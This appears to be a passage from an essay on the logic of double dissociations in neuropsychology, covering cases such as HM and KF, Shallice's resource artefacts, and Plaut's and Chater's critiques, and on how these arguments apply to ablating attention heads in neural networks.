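Neuropsychologists have long disagreed about what separate failures reveal. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a classic case involving two patients with memory problems. Patient HM could hold digits in mind for a short time but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted well with the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that memories reach the long-term store through the short-term one. The theory also implied that nobody could lose short-term memory and still form long-term memories. But patient KF learned new material normally, even though he could repeat only the first of two digits.

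The patients HM and KF together form a double dissociation, which shifted support towards theories with a separate route into long-term memory. A vision-language model that could locate objects it had failed to identify would likewise be evidence against the idea that identification comes before localization.

Tim Shallice, one of the psychologists who studied KF, also worked out how a single system could imitate this pattern. He called the result a resource artefact. Suppose that counting and colour naming use exactly the same heads, but that counting suffers early from damage while colour naming holds up for longer and then collapses. These accuracies are invented:

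| Damage to the shared heads | Counting | Colour naming |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 50% | 95% |
| Severe | 35% | 10% |

Performance is better on colour naming than on counting after light damage, and worse after severe damage. This pattern resembles a double dissociation but fails Shallice's stricter criterion, because severe damage is worse for both tasks. Davies explains that the criterion requires one kind of damage to do more harm to the first task and the other kind to do more harm to the second. Different amounts of damage to one resource can't produce that result, as long as more damage never improves performance.

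Even a double dissociation doesn't show that each task has its own module. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), Plaut used a neural network that reads words by way of their meanings. As Davies describes the experiment, one set of connections produces a rough meaning and another refines it. Removing 20% of the first set severely impaired the network's reading of abstract words but largely spared its reading of concrete ones. Removing 70% of the second set impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones. Yet every connection helps to process both kinds of word. The two sets have different jobs, but those jobs don't correspond to reading abstract words and reading concrete words.

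In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria (2005) attributes the apparent conflict between Plaut's result and his own to a difference in terminology. He and Nick Chater had concluded from simulations that damage to a fully distributed network produces only single dissociations, unless the network is so small that individual neurons behave like modules and create artefacts. Similar artefacts could affect the model trained to count Go stones, since its language part has only four attention heads.

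Chater (2003) argues in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that double dissociations can't, in general, reliably reveal how the mind is organized. The paper was part of a discussion in *Cortex* that included Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* Two tasks might share all but one tiny component each, and damage to those components would still produce an arbitrarily extreme dissociation. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, even though people don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods.

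Chater also shows that backups can create a double dissociation between tasks that normally use all the same parts. For example, someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write well on a blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* systematically damages a simple electrical system and finds that a double dissociation typically won't reveal a system's modules even when it has them.

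In 1988, Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stronger pattern, the reversed association, in which performance on two tasks moves in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. They argued that this pattern is logically sufficient to infer at least two processes, and Kadlec and van Rooij agree. The pattern doesn't show that each task has its own process, because both tasks could use both processes to different degrees.

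Davies defends double dissociations as evidence rather than proof, since evidence in science doesn't entail the theory that explains it. On his account, a double dissociation supports separate modules when they are the best available explanation, and models like Plaut's add competing explanations without making the evidence worthless. The KF case, for example, made one theory much harder to defend without proving another. Chater's position is closer to this than it may seem, because he accepts that damage can constrain theories and that even a single dissociation can be powerful if whole classes of model can't reproduce it.

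### Which objections apply to a network

Several problems with studying patients largely disappear in a neural network. Neuropsychologists have to assume that two patients had the same mental organization before their injuries, and that the damage didn't massively reorganize it. With a network, researchers can apply both kinds of damage to the same model, keep its weights fixed, and measure its performance beforehand. In patients, two functions can also fail together just because they occupy neighbouring parts of the brain, whereas researchers can remove one attention head from a network and leave the next one intact.

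Damage to a model may do more than take something away, because zero ablation can make later layers malfunction and self-repair can happen without any relearning.

Resource artefacts also remain possible, but researchers can check for them by damaging the same components to many different degrees and plotting performance on both tasks. No group of patients could provide such data.

Chater's first objection applies fully to lists of critical heads. Two tasks could differ only in their disjoint lists of twenty heads and share hundreds of other components, each too minor or too well backed up to make either list. Cross-ablation would then show a convincing double dissociation without revealing the shared components. In a network, though, researchers can measure how much the tasks share by running each task on the other's circuit and by removing groups of components outside both lists.

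Even with full access to a model, researchers must still decide what counts as a component. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes a traditional view in which a functional architecture is a set of discrete parts, each with its own function. Studies that assign one role to each head adopt much the same view. If one head does two jobs, or if one job is spread across fifty heads and several MLPs, heads are the wrong units, however precisely researchers can control them. Repeating the comparison with groups of heads that share keys and values, and with single directions inside heads, would show whether the apparent separation depends on the choice of unit.
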